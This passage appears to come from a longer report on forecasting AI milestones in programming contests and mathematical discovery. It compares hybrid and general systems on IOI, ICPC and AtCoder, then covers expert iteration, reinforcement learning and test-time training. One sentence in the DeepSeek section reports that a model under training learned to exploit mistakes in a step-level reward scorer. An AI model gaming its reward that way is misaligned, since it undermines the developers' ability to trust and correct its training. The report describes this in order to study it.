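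Later work by NVIDIA shows that designed selection procedures still help other models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) brought gpt-oss-120b, an openly available general model, to gold level on the 2025 olympiad problems by generating many candidate solutions, then clustering and ranking them. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of specialized training and selection separately on the same problems.

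| Score on IOI 2025 | Small model (30 billion parameters) | Large model (550 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| General model, one program per problem | 130 | 273 |
| After training on contest problems | 291 | 304 |
| With the GenCorrect scaffold and 50 submissions | 468 | 502 |

In each of five rounds, GenCorrect generates up to 200 programs, submits ten that behave differently from one another, and shows the model some of the results before it writes the next batch. Neither model would have reached the gold threshold of 438.3 without GenCorrect.

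Special training added 161 points for the small model but only 31 for the large one, which started out stronger but also received less of that training. GenCorrect added 177 points for the small model and slightly more, 198, for the large one. A stronger base model seems to need less domain training, as the generalist view predicts, but to benefit at least as much from a scaffold. This fits Hu and colleagues' finding that stronger models can sometimes make better use of elaborate scaffolds.

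### Live contests in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's next olympiad system reached gold level in 2025, behind only five of the 330 human contestants. That put it at the 98th percentile, up from o1-ioi's 49th a year earlier. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reports that OpenAI did not train its recent contest systems for each competition, although the evidence is the company's own statement.

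In September 2025, general models attempted the problems from the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), in which university teams of three share one computer for five hours. A problem counts as solved only if the submitted program passes every hidden test. The last gold medal went to a team that solved nine of the twelve problems.

OpenAI's system solved all twelve problems, which would have put it first. It was an ensemble of general reasoning models in which GPT-5 solved eleven and an experimental model solved the last on its ninth submission. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* reports that the system received the same problem files as the students and sent its programs to an official judge. According to Willison, OpenAI's models could run code but had no internet access.

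Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten problems in a live remote session that started ten minutes after the students'. Google DeepMind (2025) says this would have ranked second among the university teams. Its acknowledgments name a technical lead for "Gemini competitive programming", so Google at least had people working on the domain.

AtCoder, a Japanese contest organizer, also runs long contests in which entrants write programs to find the best solution they can to an optimization problem. At its 2025 heuristics final, an OpenAI model worked for ten hours without human help and came second. It led early on, but the Polish programmer known as Psyho overtook it.

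OpenAI did better at AtCoder's algorithm final in July 2026, an exhibition match at an event the company sponsored. Its system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, compared with 4,300 for the best human. It solved three of the problems quickly, but one took about three hours and another took longer. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, described the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small scaffold that let it use more computing during the contest. Minaiev estimated that OpenAI's systems from six months earlier could not have solved most of the problems.

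A month later, a hybrid system from NVIDIA beat the best human score at the informatics olympiad. Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026) reports that nearly 400 people took part and that Xu Qiwen of China won with 498.27 points. NVIDIA's system scored 535.4 during the contest, before the problems became public. NVIDIA had trained a large general model on contest solutions and adapted GenCorrect for the event to generate up to 1,800 programs per problem. The run was unofficial, and the organizers did not supervise it.

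Ficek and colleagues also ran their standard version of GenCorrect five times after the contest. It averaged 521.7 points, with scores from 495.0 to 545.8, so an unlucky run could have finished just behind Xu. All of these runs used a model with contest training, so they don't show what the original general model would have scored in the same scaffold.

By November, general models could solve at least some problems that nearly everyone in Codeforces' top division fails to solve. NetEase's *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026) describes a test on a five-day-old problem that only one of 519 contestants had solved. GPT-6.2 Astra produced a program in about 12 minutes and Gemini 4 Neon in about 15. The human winner, who had seven problems to work on rather than one, solved it almost 110 minutes into the contest. The testers switched off Claude Opus 5.5's tools for its first run, and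 it returned a command for checking its conjecture instead of a program.

The testers compared the programs with a slow but reliable program on 10,000 small cases, then checked that the two models' programs gave the same answers on six large ones. These checks make mistakes unlikely, but the testers did not submit the programs to Codeforces, so the results do not prove that the programs would pass its hidden tests.

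### What makes the scores hard to compare

Contamination is a smaller problem here than in most AI tests, because contests constantly supply new problems. Li and colleagues trained AlphaCode only on material published before its test problems. OpenAI tested its models on contests held after their training data ended, and searched that data for copies of the problems. The live results are even less likely to be contaminated, since nobody outside the organizing teams had seen the problems. As with the mathematics olympiad, both models and people can still practice on similar problems.

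The submission rules differ in ways that favor the machines. OpenAI let o3 make ten attempts against Codeforces' full set of tests, whereas people see results from only a smaller set during the contest. Even the same limit can affect people and machines differently, since fifty submissions are probably more than most people can use in an olympiad session but few for a system choosing among 10,000 programs.

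Computing power was even less equal. NVIDIA used up to 760 of its GB300 chips at the olympiad, and Ficek and colleagues caution that their system matched the contestants' time and submissions but not their resources. Models can also work on every problem at once. OpenAI partly corrected for this in o3's Codeforces rating by giving o3 the median score of the people who had solved each problem with the same number of failed attempts. Scoring o3 on its actual speed would have given it a higher rating.

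The Codeforces ratings are estimates, so combining figures from different groups is risky. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) gives GPT-5.2 a rating of 2590 on contests from the first half of 2025, lower than OpenAI's figure for the much older o3. It also puts Gemini 3 Pro at the 99.8th percentile with a rating of 2440, while OpenAI's estimate puts o3 at the same percentile with 2724. These differences probably come more from the contests, attempts and reference populations than from the models.

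Percentiles also make the top of the human range look closer than it is. The person who solved NetEase's hard problem had a rating of 3659. That is 935 points above o3's rating, a gap almost as large as the one between AlphaCode and o1-ioi. If ratings from different years are comparable, o3 would finish ahead of that person in roughly one contest in 220. OpenAI noted that the best people still solved more problems than o3.

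### The crossing time

The table lists the main results by the date of the contest or the system's announcement. A general system still counts as general if its only addition is a simple or learned method for choosing answers.

| Date | System | Type | Compared with | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | AlphaCode | hybrid | contest entrants | 46th percentile |
| December 2023 | AlphaCode 2 | hybrid | contest entrants | 85th percentile |
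| May 2024 | GPT-4o | general | Codeforces users | 11th percentile |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | general | Codeforces users | 62nd percentile |
| September 2024 | o1 | general | Codeforces users | 89th percentile |
| September 2024 | o1-ioi | hybrid | Codeforces users | 98th percentile |
| September 2024 | o1-ioi | hybrid | IOI contestants | 49th percentile |
| December 2024 | o3 | general | Codeforces users | 99.8th percentile |
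| August 2025 | OpenAI's olympiad system | general | IOI contestants | 98th percentile |
| September 2025 | OpenAI's ensemble | general | ICPC teams | first |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's AtCoder system | general | AtCoder finalists | first |
| August 2026 | NVIDIA's system | hybrid | IOI contestants | first |

General models went from the 11th percentile of Codeforces users to first place at the ICPC in 1.3 years and at AtCoder in 2.2 years. The AtCoder figure is better for comparison with individual people because the ICPC is a team contest. Both periods cover nearly the whole range of people who compete, so they are more comparable to the 49 years for chess than the olympiad figures are. Earlier general models may have reached GPT-4o's level before 2024, which would make both periods somewhat longer.

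AlphaCode and o1-preview are a useful starting point for comparing hybrids with general models, because AlphaCode's estimated rating of 1238 was almost the same as o1-preview's 1258.

| Systems counted | Start, at a rating of about 1250 | Years to a rating of at least 2200 | Years to first place at a major contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrids only | early 2022 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| General models only | September 2024 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
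| Both pooled | early 2022 | 2.6 | 3.6 |

How systems are classified affects the crossing time more here than it did for the mathematics olympiad, where the difference was about a year at most. Counting only general models makes the crossing look several times faster, again mainly because they started late. The hybrids' progress also depended on general models, since AlphaCode 2 was built on Gemini Pro and o1-ioi on o1.

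The hybrids' lead shrank as performance rose. General models took about two and a half years to match AlphaCode, but o1 reached roughly AlphaCode 2's level within nine months, and o3 passed o1-ioi after three. General models then took first place at the ICPC before any hybrid had beaten the best human score at the olympiad. The three-month gap partly reflects OpenAI's release schedule, since OpenAI built both systems. Still, forecasters who use hybrid milestones to predict what general models will do can't assume a fixed delay.

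## Training general models to do what the search did

OpenAI's o3 beat o1-ioi without a hand-written strategy for choosing programs, but it had much more training. Training can teach a model to do what a scaffold did in several ways. In expert iteration, a search finds solutions and the model trains on them. In distillation, a model trains on the outputs of another system. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model answers questions, a program checks the answers, and training makes the answers that pass more likely.

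### One round of expert iteration

Expert iteration repeats a short loop:

1. The model attempts each problem many times, often with a search guiding it.
2. A verifier rejects the failures.
3. The model trains on the solutions that pass.
4. The improved model tries the same problems again, or harder ones.

AlphaGo Zero did a version of this in self-play, training its network to imitate the moves its search selected. In theorem proving, the model learns from the individual steps of proofs its search found, according to the survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026).

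An invented example shows what one round can do. Suppose the search makes 50 independent attempts at each of 1,000 problems. The success rates before and after training are assumptions, and the numbers of problems solved are calculated from them.

| Problems | Success per attempt | Solved in 50 attempts | Success per attempt after training | Solved in the next 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 easy | 50% | 200 | 80% | 200 |
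| 500 medium | 2% | 318 | 20% | 500 |
| 300 hard | 0.01% | 1 or 2 | 0.5% | 67 |

With one attempt per problem, the model would have solved about 110 problems before training and about 260 after it. The trained model can now do part of what the search did, although 50 attempts per problem by the old model still solved more, about 520. The next round of search also gets further because it starts with a better model. But the model can't learn from problems that the search never solves.

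### What worked for DeepSeek and what failed

The Chinese company DeepSeek describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its experimental model R1-Zero started as a general language model and practised on mathematics, programming and logic. It wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program scored them. Training then used each answer's advantage over the rest of its group,

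$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where r is the score. If four of the 16 answers are right and score 1 while the others score 0, each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question, as in expert iteration.

During training, R1-Zero's score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer, because the model increasingly checked its work, backtracked and tried other approaches, as a search does, but within a single answer.

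Repeated sampling was a poor substitute for this training. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length, scored 9.3% with one answer and only 13.4% with the most common of 64 answers. R1, the finished model that followed R1-Zero, scored 79.8% with one answer.

DeepSeek had also tried two more elaborate methods. One was a process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning instead of just the final answer. The developers found it hard to define a step and to judge whether it was right. The model being trained also learned to exploit mistakes in the scoring, and retraining the scorer made training more complicated.

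R1's developers also tried Monte Carlo tree search, modelled on AlphaGo's. They had a language model divide its answers into steps, used a value model to guide the search, and trained both models on the results. But a text has far more possible continuations than a chess position has moves. The developers limited how far the search could extend each branch, which left it stuck on mediocre solutions. The value model was also too hard to train for repeated rounds of search and training to keep improving the results.

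DeepSeek warned against concluding from these failures that the methods can't work. AlphaProof avoids part of the difficulty because Lean defines what a step is and rejects illegal ones. Later in 2025, *DeepSearch* put a modified tree search back into reinforcement learning for reasoning models. It compares unfinished lines of reasoning across the whole tree when choosing which to extend, instead of starting from the root each time.

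DeepSeek used distillation to pass on what R1 had learned, training smaller models on 800,000 examples produced with R1. This took less compute than training the smaller models with reinforcement learning. One distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the AIME, while a model of the same size trained with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning scored 47.0%. DeepSeek thinks that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning, since distillation needs a teacher model that already has the ability.

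### What Gemini took from AlphaProof

Google has published much less about how Gemini Deep Think learned to win an Olympiad gold medal. The announcement, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025), mentions theorem-proving data without naming its source. Pushmeet Kohli, Google DeepMind's head of science, said in an interview that lessons and training data from AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry went into Deep Think, including training signals from formal proofs. Such proofs make good training material because Lean has already checked them. Neither Kohli nor the announcement says how much these lessons and data helped. People also moved between the projects. The credits list Trieu Trinh and Yuri Chervonyi, who were first authors on the papers about the two versions of AlphaGeometry, among Deep Think's main contributors.

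Results from the same family of models suggest that Deep Think does work that a scaffold could also do. The Decoder reports that the standard Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 31.5% on the 2025 Olympiad. With Huang and Yang's scaffold, it solved five of the six problems, as many as Deep Think solved without one.

However, some of the search may have moved into the way Google runs the model instead of into its weights, even though a user sees one model giving one answer. A later Google paper, *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026), describes Deep Think's parallel thinking as "exploring multiple proof branches simultaneously" and compares it to tree search. The version in that paper also ran a long series of checks on its output.

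Google also kept AlphaProof. *Formal Conjectures*, published in May 2026, used a slightly updated version in its tests as a separate prover alongside Gemini. This is weak evidence that Gemini lacked the ability to write the proofs itself, since Gemini in a simple loop did almost as well without AlphaProof as with it on the nine Erdős problems.

### Learning from searches on 371 tasks

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve discard most of the experience from a search when it ends. In *Evolution Fine-Tuning*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to train models on this kind of experience. They ran OpenEvolve, the open imitation of AlphaEvolve, on 371 optimization tasks with a large teacher model, and recorded about 157,000 usable edits. Only 39% of the edits improved the program. The researchers trained small models on about 30,000 of these improvements, taken from 355 of the tasks.

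They then put the trained models back into OpenEvolve and tested them on 22 tasks kept separate from the training tasks as far as possible. The first column of gains covers ten tasks in mathematics, algorithm design and computer systems, and the second covers six programming problems scored from 0 to 100.

| Size of model | Average gain on ten tasks | Average programming score, before and after |
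|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 1.6% | 0 → 6.1 |
| 4 billion | 3.4% | 14.5 → 32.0 |
| 8 billion | 3.2% | 24.2 → 24.6 |
| 9 billion | 10.2% | 32.5 → 46.0 |

The largest model's average gain of 10.2% comes largely from circle packing, where its score rose by 65%, from 1.17 to 1.94. That is still far below AlphaEvolve's 2.64. The median gain over the ten tasks was about 2%. Performance also fell in some cases, including by 62% for the 4-billion-parameter model on a problem about matrices.

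The effect of training depended on which of the search's edits the model learned from. On the Erdős minimum overlap problem, where lower scores are better, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.404 before training and 0.381 after training only on edits that improved the program. After training on all the edits, including those that changed nothing or made the program worse, it scored 0.492, worse than before training.

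This is distillation as well as expert iteration, because the examples came from a teacher with 397 billion parameters. Lee and colleagues did not compare it with training on the teacher's ordinary programs, so some of the gain may simply be better coding. The trained models had learned to suggest better edits, but they still needed OpenEvolve to store programs and choose which to edit next.

### Training on a single problem

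Other researchers have instead trained a general model on only the problem they want to solve. AlphaProof did this earlier with variations of a theorem. ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover do it with programs like those AlphaEvolve writes, updating the model during the search.

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, present TTT-Discover, which trains an open model with 120 billion parameters for 50 steps. At each step the model writes 512 programs, which makes 25,600 in all, at a cost of about $500 per problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score, but a record needs only one excellent program. TTT-Discover therefore maximizes

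$$J=\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right],$$

where R is a program's score and β controls how strongly training favors the highest scores. Suppose a safe approach always scores 1, while a risky one scores 2 a tenth of the time and 0.5 otherwise. The safe approach has the better average, 1 compared with 0.65. With β set to 5, J is 5 for the safe approach and 7.7 for the risky one, so training favors the gamble.

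TTT-Discover lowered the bound in the minimum overlap problem from AlphaEvolve's 0.380924 to 0.380876. Plain sampling with the same model and number of programs reached 0.380906, which also beat AlphaEvolve, so the training doesn't account for all of the improvement.

An ablation on a different task, writing a fast kernel (a small program that runs on a graphics chip), separates the effects of training and search. "Search" here means giving the model earlier programs to improve.

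| Method | Best running time, in millionths of a second |
|---|---|
| Best human entry | 1,371 |
| Training and search | 1,203 |
| Search without training | 2,061 |
| Training without search | 5,274 |
| Neither | 5,352 |

Training hardly helped when the model had to start every program from scratch, but training combined with search beat the best human entry. Each figure comes from one run, and the comparison matched the number of programs but not the total cost. Still, on this task training made the search more effective and did not replace it. Gupta and colleagues tested TTT-Discover's search without its training and found that the search's extra features did not consistently help.

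*ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters. Its results on circle packing slightly exceed the best from systems built on far larger models, but the model did nearly as well there without any updates to its weights. Training helped more on a problem about autocorrelation inequalities, where it improved the best bound from 1.5084 to 1.4930.

### A temporary specialist

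The model produced by such a run is trained on thousands of attempts at one problem, and people usually discard its new weights afterwards. Measured by how much training it received for the specific milestone, it is as specialized as a system can be. But Yuksekgonul and colleagues used nearly the same settings for mathematics, graphics chips, programming contests and gene-expression data. Each new problem needed a description, a scoring program and sometimes a starting program.

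TTT-Discover makes a separate specialist for each task, as AlphaZero did, but it starts from a model that can already program. A forecaster would do better to classify the whole procedure than the specialized model it produces. The procedure is fairly general, as long as people can score the answers. It doesn't yet work on problems where an answer is either right or wrong, because it needs to reward partial progress.

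Even the copy may not be a pure specialist. Wang and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on circle packing, then used it on other optimization problems without further training. On average it did much better than the original model, and it often did as well as models trained on those problems. Another design, described in *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026), uses two models. A small one trains on the problem and suggests changes of strategy, while a larger one with fixed weights writes the solutions.

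Broad practice may also add little once a model can practise on the problem itself. When Lee and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter model directly on the minimum overlap problem, it reached 0.380948, compared with 0.380956 for the same model without the earlier broad practice. On two circle-packing problems, the results were identical with and without it.

### New ability or more reliable ability

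Reinforcement learning might teach a model to solve problems it could not solve before, or it might only make the model produce more often the solutions it could already produce occasionally. R1-Zero's rise from 15.6% to 77.9% is compatible with either. If the original model had a 15.6% chance on every problem, 64 attempts at each would have solved practically all of them. If it always solved the same few problems and never the rest, more attempts would have added nothing. DeepSeek doesn't report how the original model did with 64 attempts.

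Some evidence suggests that this training mainly makes a model more reliable at what it can already do. DeepSeek saw no meaningful gains in early experiments with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, and concluded that the training depends heavily on the capacity of the base model. When ThetaEvolve's 8-billion-parameter model was tested, training improved the average run more than the best run on three of four problems, though each setting had only three runs.

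The kernel results look more like new ability, since the trained model found a better program than any the untrained one found with the same search and number of attempts. The smaller ThetaEvolve model also scored 2.52 on circle packing with training and never got above 2.25 without it. The untrained models might still have found those programs with enough attempts, but that possibility has little practical meaning.

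The difference between reliability and ability also depends on how many attempts someone can make. In the invented example, training raised the success rate on hard problems from 0.01% to 0.5%. Although this only improved reliability, it raised the number of problems the search could solve from one or two to 67, and those solutions could then train the next model. For measuring a crossing time, reliability counts as ability because exams and contests give people few attempts. The distinction matters more for predicting how much training can improve a given base model.

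### How far the training transfers

Practice on checkable problems improves performance on other checkable problems. The circle-packing model is one example. Lee and colleagues also found that increasing the number of training tasks from 15 to 355 raised results on held-out tasks by an average of 14.1%. But all of these tasks involve writing a program that gets a score, so the results provide little evidence about whether such practice would improve research taste or legal work.

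R1-Zero is a better test of wider transfer, and its results were mixed. It scored higher than its base model on short factual questions (30.3%, up from 20.1%) and on an exam covering many subjects (68.9%, up from 64.4%). It scored lower on following instructions about the form of an answer (46.6%, down from 58.6%). In a comparison of general chat responses, it scored 24.7%, while DeepSeek-V3, which had the same base but ordinary training for conversation, scored 70.0%.

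DeepSeek fixed much of this in R1 by adding examples of writing and other general tasks, and by using models of human preferences as well as strict checkers. R1 scored 87.6% on the chat comparison. It also improved in the social sciences and humanities. This surprised its developers, who thought longer reasoning might help it understand the questions. R1 had also trained on general material, so those gains can't be credited to training in mathematics and programming alone.

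There is reasonable evidence that a general model can transfer search-like skills from one optimization problem to another, but much weaker evidence that those skills transfer to work nobody can check automatically. Expecting fast progress in mathematics to lead to faster improvement in research taste depends on the second kind of transfer.

### Dating a milestone after absorption

When a general model learns from a hybrid, their milestones are no longer independent. Suppose a hybrid takes five years to go from the bottom of a human range to the top, and a general model trained on its solutions then does the same in two months. Those two months measure how long it takes to copy an existing ability. They would be a poor forecast for a skill that no system has yet mastered, because learning it would still require the long search.

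The date of the general model's result still shows when general models could do the task. To estimate how long a new skill will take, the forecaster should count from the field's first weak system and record whether the later model trained on an earlier system's outputs. According to Kohli, Deep Think learned partly from AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, so its Olympiad gold was not independent of the silver those hybrid systems earned a year earlier.

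How soon general models can do what the search did also depends on how much effort goes into training them. Latent Space's *Captaining IMO Gold, Deep Think, On-Policy RL, Feeling the AGI in Singapore* describes how the team of Yi Tay, a researcher behind Deep Think, grew from a dozen people to more than 300 as Google DeepMind turned to reinforcement learning.

The date of a milestone also depends on which version of a model is counted. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* notes that the public version was a "variation" of the one that won gold. A milestone reached by a specially prepared version shows what a company can make its general model do, but the public model may not reach it until some time later.

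In several cases, training has replaced only part of the search. TTT-Discover still needs its store of earlier programs. Sampling 64 answers from R1 and taking the most common one still raised its AIME score from 79.8% to 86.7%. Training has done least to replace the verifier. DeepSeek found that R1-Zero's success depended heavily on reliable scoring. For open-ended questions and creative writing, where reliable scores are hard to define, DeepSeek still relied on training with examples.

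## Discoveries that have no human skill range

Contests produce a human range because many people attempt the same problems under the same rules, but for discoveries the only human performance to compare an AI system with is the best result in the literature. When a system finds a better arrangement of spheres or proves an open conjecture, nobody knows how an average mathematician would have done on the same problem in the same time. Without a bottom to the range, there is no date when AI reached it, and so no crossing time.

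The best published result is a poor guide to the top of the range as well, because it depends on how many people tried. In a hypothetical example, a competent mathematician who spends a month trying to beat a record has a 5% chance of succeeding. If only two people have tried, there was a 90% chance that both would fail. An AI no better than either of them, but able to make 100 independent attempts, would have a 99.4% chance of beating the record. Its developers could truthfully say that it had beaten the best human result, but this would show only that few people had tried.

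### Spheres in eleven dimensions

The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch another sphere of the same size without overlapping. In three dimensions it is 12. Mathematicians know the exact number only in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24. In other dimensions, each explicit arrangement gives a lower bound, and anyone who fits in one more sphere than the best known arrangement sets a record.

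| Lower bound in 11 dimensions | Who found it |
|---|---|
| 582 | people, whose record stood for about 40 years |
| 592 (2022) | Mikhail Ganzhinov, a doctoral student at Aalto University |
| 593 (May 2025) | AlphaEvolve |
| 594 (spring 2026) | AI agents on the website EinsteinArena |
| 604 (spring 2026) | agents that EinsteinArena's developers set to work on the 594 |

AlphaEvolve added one sphere to a three-year-old bound. Ganzhinov had added ten by searching only among highly symmetric arrangements. In October 2025, *Researcher cracks new ‘kissing number’ bounds*, a news item from the Finnish research institute HIIT, quoted Ganzhinov as calling the 11-dimensional bound "still quite weak" and predicting that it could go well beyond 600.

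The record number of spheres passed 600 within seven months. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon et al., 2026) describes EinsteinArena, a site where agents submit solutions to open problems, download the best ones so far and discuss them. One agent posted an arrangement of 594 spheres that overlapped slightly. Another replaced the scoring function with one that was easier to optimize, which cut the measured overlap from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁵⁰. By then the numbers describing the angles between the spheres were almost whole numbers, and rounding them gave an exact arrangement. The arrangements of 594 to 600 spheres all shared the same 496 positions, which led an agent to search a larger family of exact arrangements, where it found one with 604.

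It is hard to say what kind of system produced the 594. EinsteinArena doesn't require the people who run agents to identify themselves, so the amount of human guidance is unknown. The work also passed between several agents with different owners.

AI had less success in 12 dimensions. *GigaEvo*, an open-source system that evolves programs as AlphaEvolve does, only matched the bound of 840, according to *GigaEvo* (2025). *Structure of kissing arrangements in ℝ^12* (2026) calls that dimension a remarkable exception to a recent run of new bounds in dimensions 10, 11, 13, 14, 17, 18 and 19. People produced many of those bounds. In *Improved kissing numbers in seventeen through twenty-one dimensions* (2024), for example, Henry Cohn and Anqi Li made the first progress in those dimensions in over 50 years. AlphaEvolve therefore set its record while people were also making rapid progress on the same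 problem, so the record is little help in judging whether AI was better at it than people.

### Sums and differences of sets

For a set U of whole numbers, U + U contains every sum of two members and U − U every difference. There are usually more differences than sums, because 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 are the same number while 3 − 5 and 5 − 3 are not. The problem asks how far the differences can outnumber the sums, measured by an exponent θ that can be at most 4/3. Any finite set of non-negative whole numbers that includes zero proves a lower bound:

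$$\theta\ge 1+\frac{\log\left(|U-U|/|U+U|\right)}{\log\left(2\max(U)+1\right)}$$

One set of 221 numbers has 2,075 sums, 2,307 differences and a largest member of 1,190, which gives a bound of 1.0136. A set gives a better bound if it has many more differences than sums without containing very large numbers.

Three mathematicians reached a bound of 1.14465 in 2007. On May 14, 2025, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve had raised it to 1.1584 with a set of 54,265 numbers. People then improved on AlphaEvolve's result. *Sums and differences of sets (improvement over AlphaEvolve)* (Gerbicz, 2025), dated eight days after the announcement, raised the bound to 1.173050.

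Gerbicz started from the 2007 construction, which turns a list of small numbers into one large number by giving each entry its own digit. The construction leaves room in every digit for the largest possible entry, although most entries are small. Gerbicz capped the entries at 5, so base 11 was enough and the numbers in the set became much smaller. A search that took less than a second on one processor core found a bound of 1.162997, already better than AlphaEvolve's. A larger version took about 15 hours to confirm. That summer, Zheng worked out the limit of the construction, 1.173077, in *Sums and differences of sets* (2025).

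Gerbicz's gain over AlphaEvolve was slightly larger than AlphaEvolve's gain over the 2007 bound. Gerbicz's idea is short enough that someone would probably have found it earlier if many people had been looking. AlphaEvolve's search may also have been unsuited to finding it. Gerbicz's final set has more than 10^43,546 members, too many for a scoring program to list, so Gerbicz counted them with formulas.

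AlphaEvolve's result is still nontrivial, since none of the methods in the $20 tests by Gideoni and colleagues matched what people had done on this problem in 2007.

### Substitutes for a human range

Forecasters who want to use discoveries need a substitute for the missing distribution of human skill. The age of a record is the easiest to look up, but it mostly reflects how much attention a problem has received, as with Erdős Problem 12. AlphaEvolve beat the bound on sums and differences after 18 years, and its own bound was beaten eight days later.

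As the invented example suggests, the number of earlier attempts and the effort behind them would be much more informative. But people seldom publish failures, and *GigaEvo*'s unsuccessful search in 12 dimensions is one of the exceptions. Even EinsteinArena, which could easily count attempts, does not store submissions that fail to improve on an agent's own best score.

The size of a gain is easy to measure but hard to interpret. In 11 dimensions, people added ten spheres in about 40 years, an average of one every four years. AlphaEvolve added one more after three years, roughly matching that rate, and another 11 followed within a year, far exceeding it. But people's ten spheres came in one jump after decades without progress, so they barely establish a trend.

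Later improvements are a better test because they show how much further a record could be improved. The table compares AlphaEvolve's first published gains with later gains made by others or by further runs of AlphaEvolve. The earlier bounds come from Gideoni and colleagues, and most of the later ones come from Bianchi and colleagues.

| Problem | Before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve, May 2025 | Later bound | Later gain compared with AlphaEvolve's |
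|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 592 | 593 | 604 | 11 times |
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380868 | about 19 times |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.88922 | 0.8962 | 0.9626 | 9.5 times |
| Sums and differences (higher) | 1.14465 | 1.1584 | 1.173077 | 1.1 times |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.5098 | 1.5053 | 1.50286 | half |

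On three of these five problems, the later gain was at least nine times as large as AlphaEvolve's. The old records were evidently far from the limit, so beating them was easier than the word "record" implies. These five problems are not a neutral sample, because people and agents kept working on problems where they expected progress. AlphaEvolve's bound for the Heilbronn triangle problem, for example, still stood on EinsteinArena in May 2026.

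Raw gains are even less comparable between problems. In *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that their multi-agent system, Qiushi Engine, improved the bounds in 19 dimensions. The gains range from one extra sphere in dimension 25 to 8,736 in dimension 43. Adding the single sphere required moving a layer of 552 others together to make room, so the smaller gain was not necessarily easier to achieve.

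Expert estimates of difficulty work best if someone writes them down before the result. Ganzhinov's remark correctly indicated that 593 was not close to a limit. Forecasts about the Riemann hypothesis were much worse. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the date on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2035 shortly before the proof and had been in the 2040s in July. Many forecasters there rarely update their numbers, as Mowshowitz notes, but the proof was still a far bigger surprise than one more sphere. How surprising a result is depends on how badly people predicted AI as well as how hard the problem was.

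A success rate over a fixed list of problems counts the failures too. AlphaEvolve beat the best known result on about a fifth of its list, and AlphaProof Nexus solved nine of 353 Erdős problems. If the list stays fixed, newer systems can attempt it and their rates can be compared over time. The rate still has no human range, because people have by definition solved none of the open problems on the list, and it depends on who compiled the list. A count of successes alone is a much weaker measure. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports, citing Quanta Magazine, that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October 2026, most of them from a single prompt. Calculating a success rate would require the number of problems the model tried.

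Fixed lists are the most useful of these substitutes for tracking AI, and records of human effort would be the most useful for judging a single result. The others can be very misleading, even on well-documented problems.

### Quantum circuits from teams of agents

The largest figure among the results of late 2026 is a 290-fold improvement to a quantum routine for the arcsine function, reported in *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues, 2026). The improvement is in the resources the circuit needs, not its speed. The paper measures these by multiplying the number of qubits by the number of T gates, which are resource-intensive on error-corrected quantum computers.

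The researchers had teams of Gemini 4 agents improve the routine in two steps. The agents first worked with circuits that an ordinary computer can test in seconds, and cut the cost from over 108 million to 415,000, a factor of 260. The researchers then allowed circuits that are hard to check without a proof in Lean, and the agents cut the cost by another 11%, to 370,000. Nearly all of the reduction therefore came from the step that used fast testing of the kind AlphaEvolve relies on.

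The baseline was a published routine from 2018. The three scientific simulations in the same work had more recent baselines and showed smaller gains.

| Task | Published baseline | Reduction in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Arcsine | 2018 | over 290-fold |
| Energy loss of particles in fusion fuel | 2024 | 11.8-fold |
| Movement of a light-driven molecule | 2026 | 8.2-fold |
| Energy levels of a drug-metabolizing enzyme | 2025, with later updates | 2.5-fold |

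Four different tasks can't establish a pattern, but this is what one would expect if each gain depended partly on how little attention the problem had received. The size of a gain also depends on the baseline. The new circuit would appear to need about a fifth of the resources in the published estimate for the enzyme. Before making the comparison, the researchers updated that estimate with other people's recent improvements and adjusted it for the harder task they had set, which halved the apparent gain.

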